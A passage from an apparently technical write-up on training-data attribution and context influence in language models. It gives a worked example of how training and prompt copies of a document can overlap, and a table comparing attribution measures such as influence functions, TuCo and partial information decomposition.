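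*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. Someone could be tempted to choose a PID measure for the same reason.

Attribution and context influence can both measure the change in surprise when a document is removed, but the two scores can miss an overlap between training and context. Suppose a document is in both the training data and the prompt. The model gives the right answer 95% of the time with both copies, 90% with either one alone, and 10% with neither. Removing either copy raises the surprise of the right answer by only 0.08 bits, while removing both raises it by 3.25 bits. Anyone who saw only the two separate scores would think the document hardly mattered. They would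 have to test all four combinations to see the overlap, as in a crossed design.

### The measures compared

The table below adds PID for comparison. Its "no" for one model reflects the fact that weights that never vary carry 0 bits.

| Measure | Works on one model? | Works on one response? | Needs the training data? | Handles synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion score | Yes | No, but works on one prompt | No | No |
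| Susceptibility score | Yes | No | No | Partly: averaged over models, it includes synergy but can't separate it |
| Targeted persuasion score | Yes | No, but works on one prompt | No | No |
| Knowledge-conflict test | Yes | No, it gives a rate | No | No |
| Context influence | Yes | Yes | No | No, each necessary piece gets full credit |
| TuCo | Yes, with its pre-trained version | Yes | No | No, it counts some interactions as pre-training |
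| Influence functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they score examples separately |
| PID | No | Only with a pointwise measure | No | Yes, but the amount depends on the PID measure |
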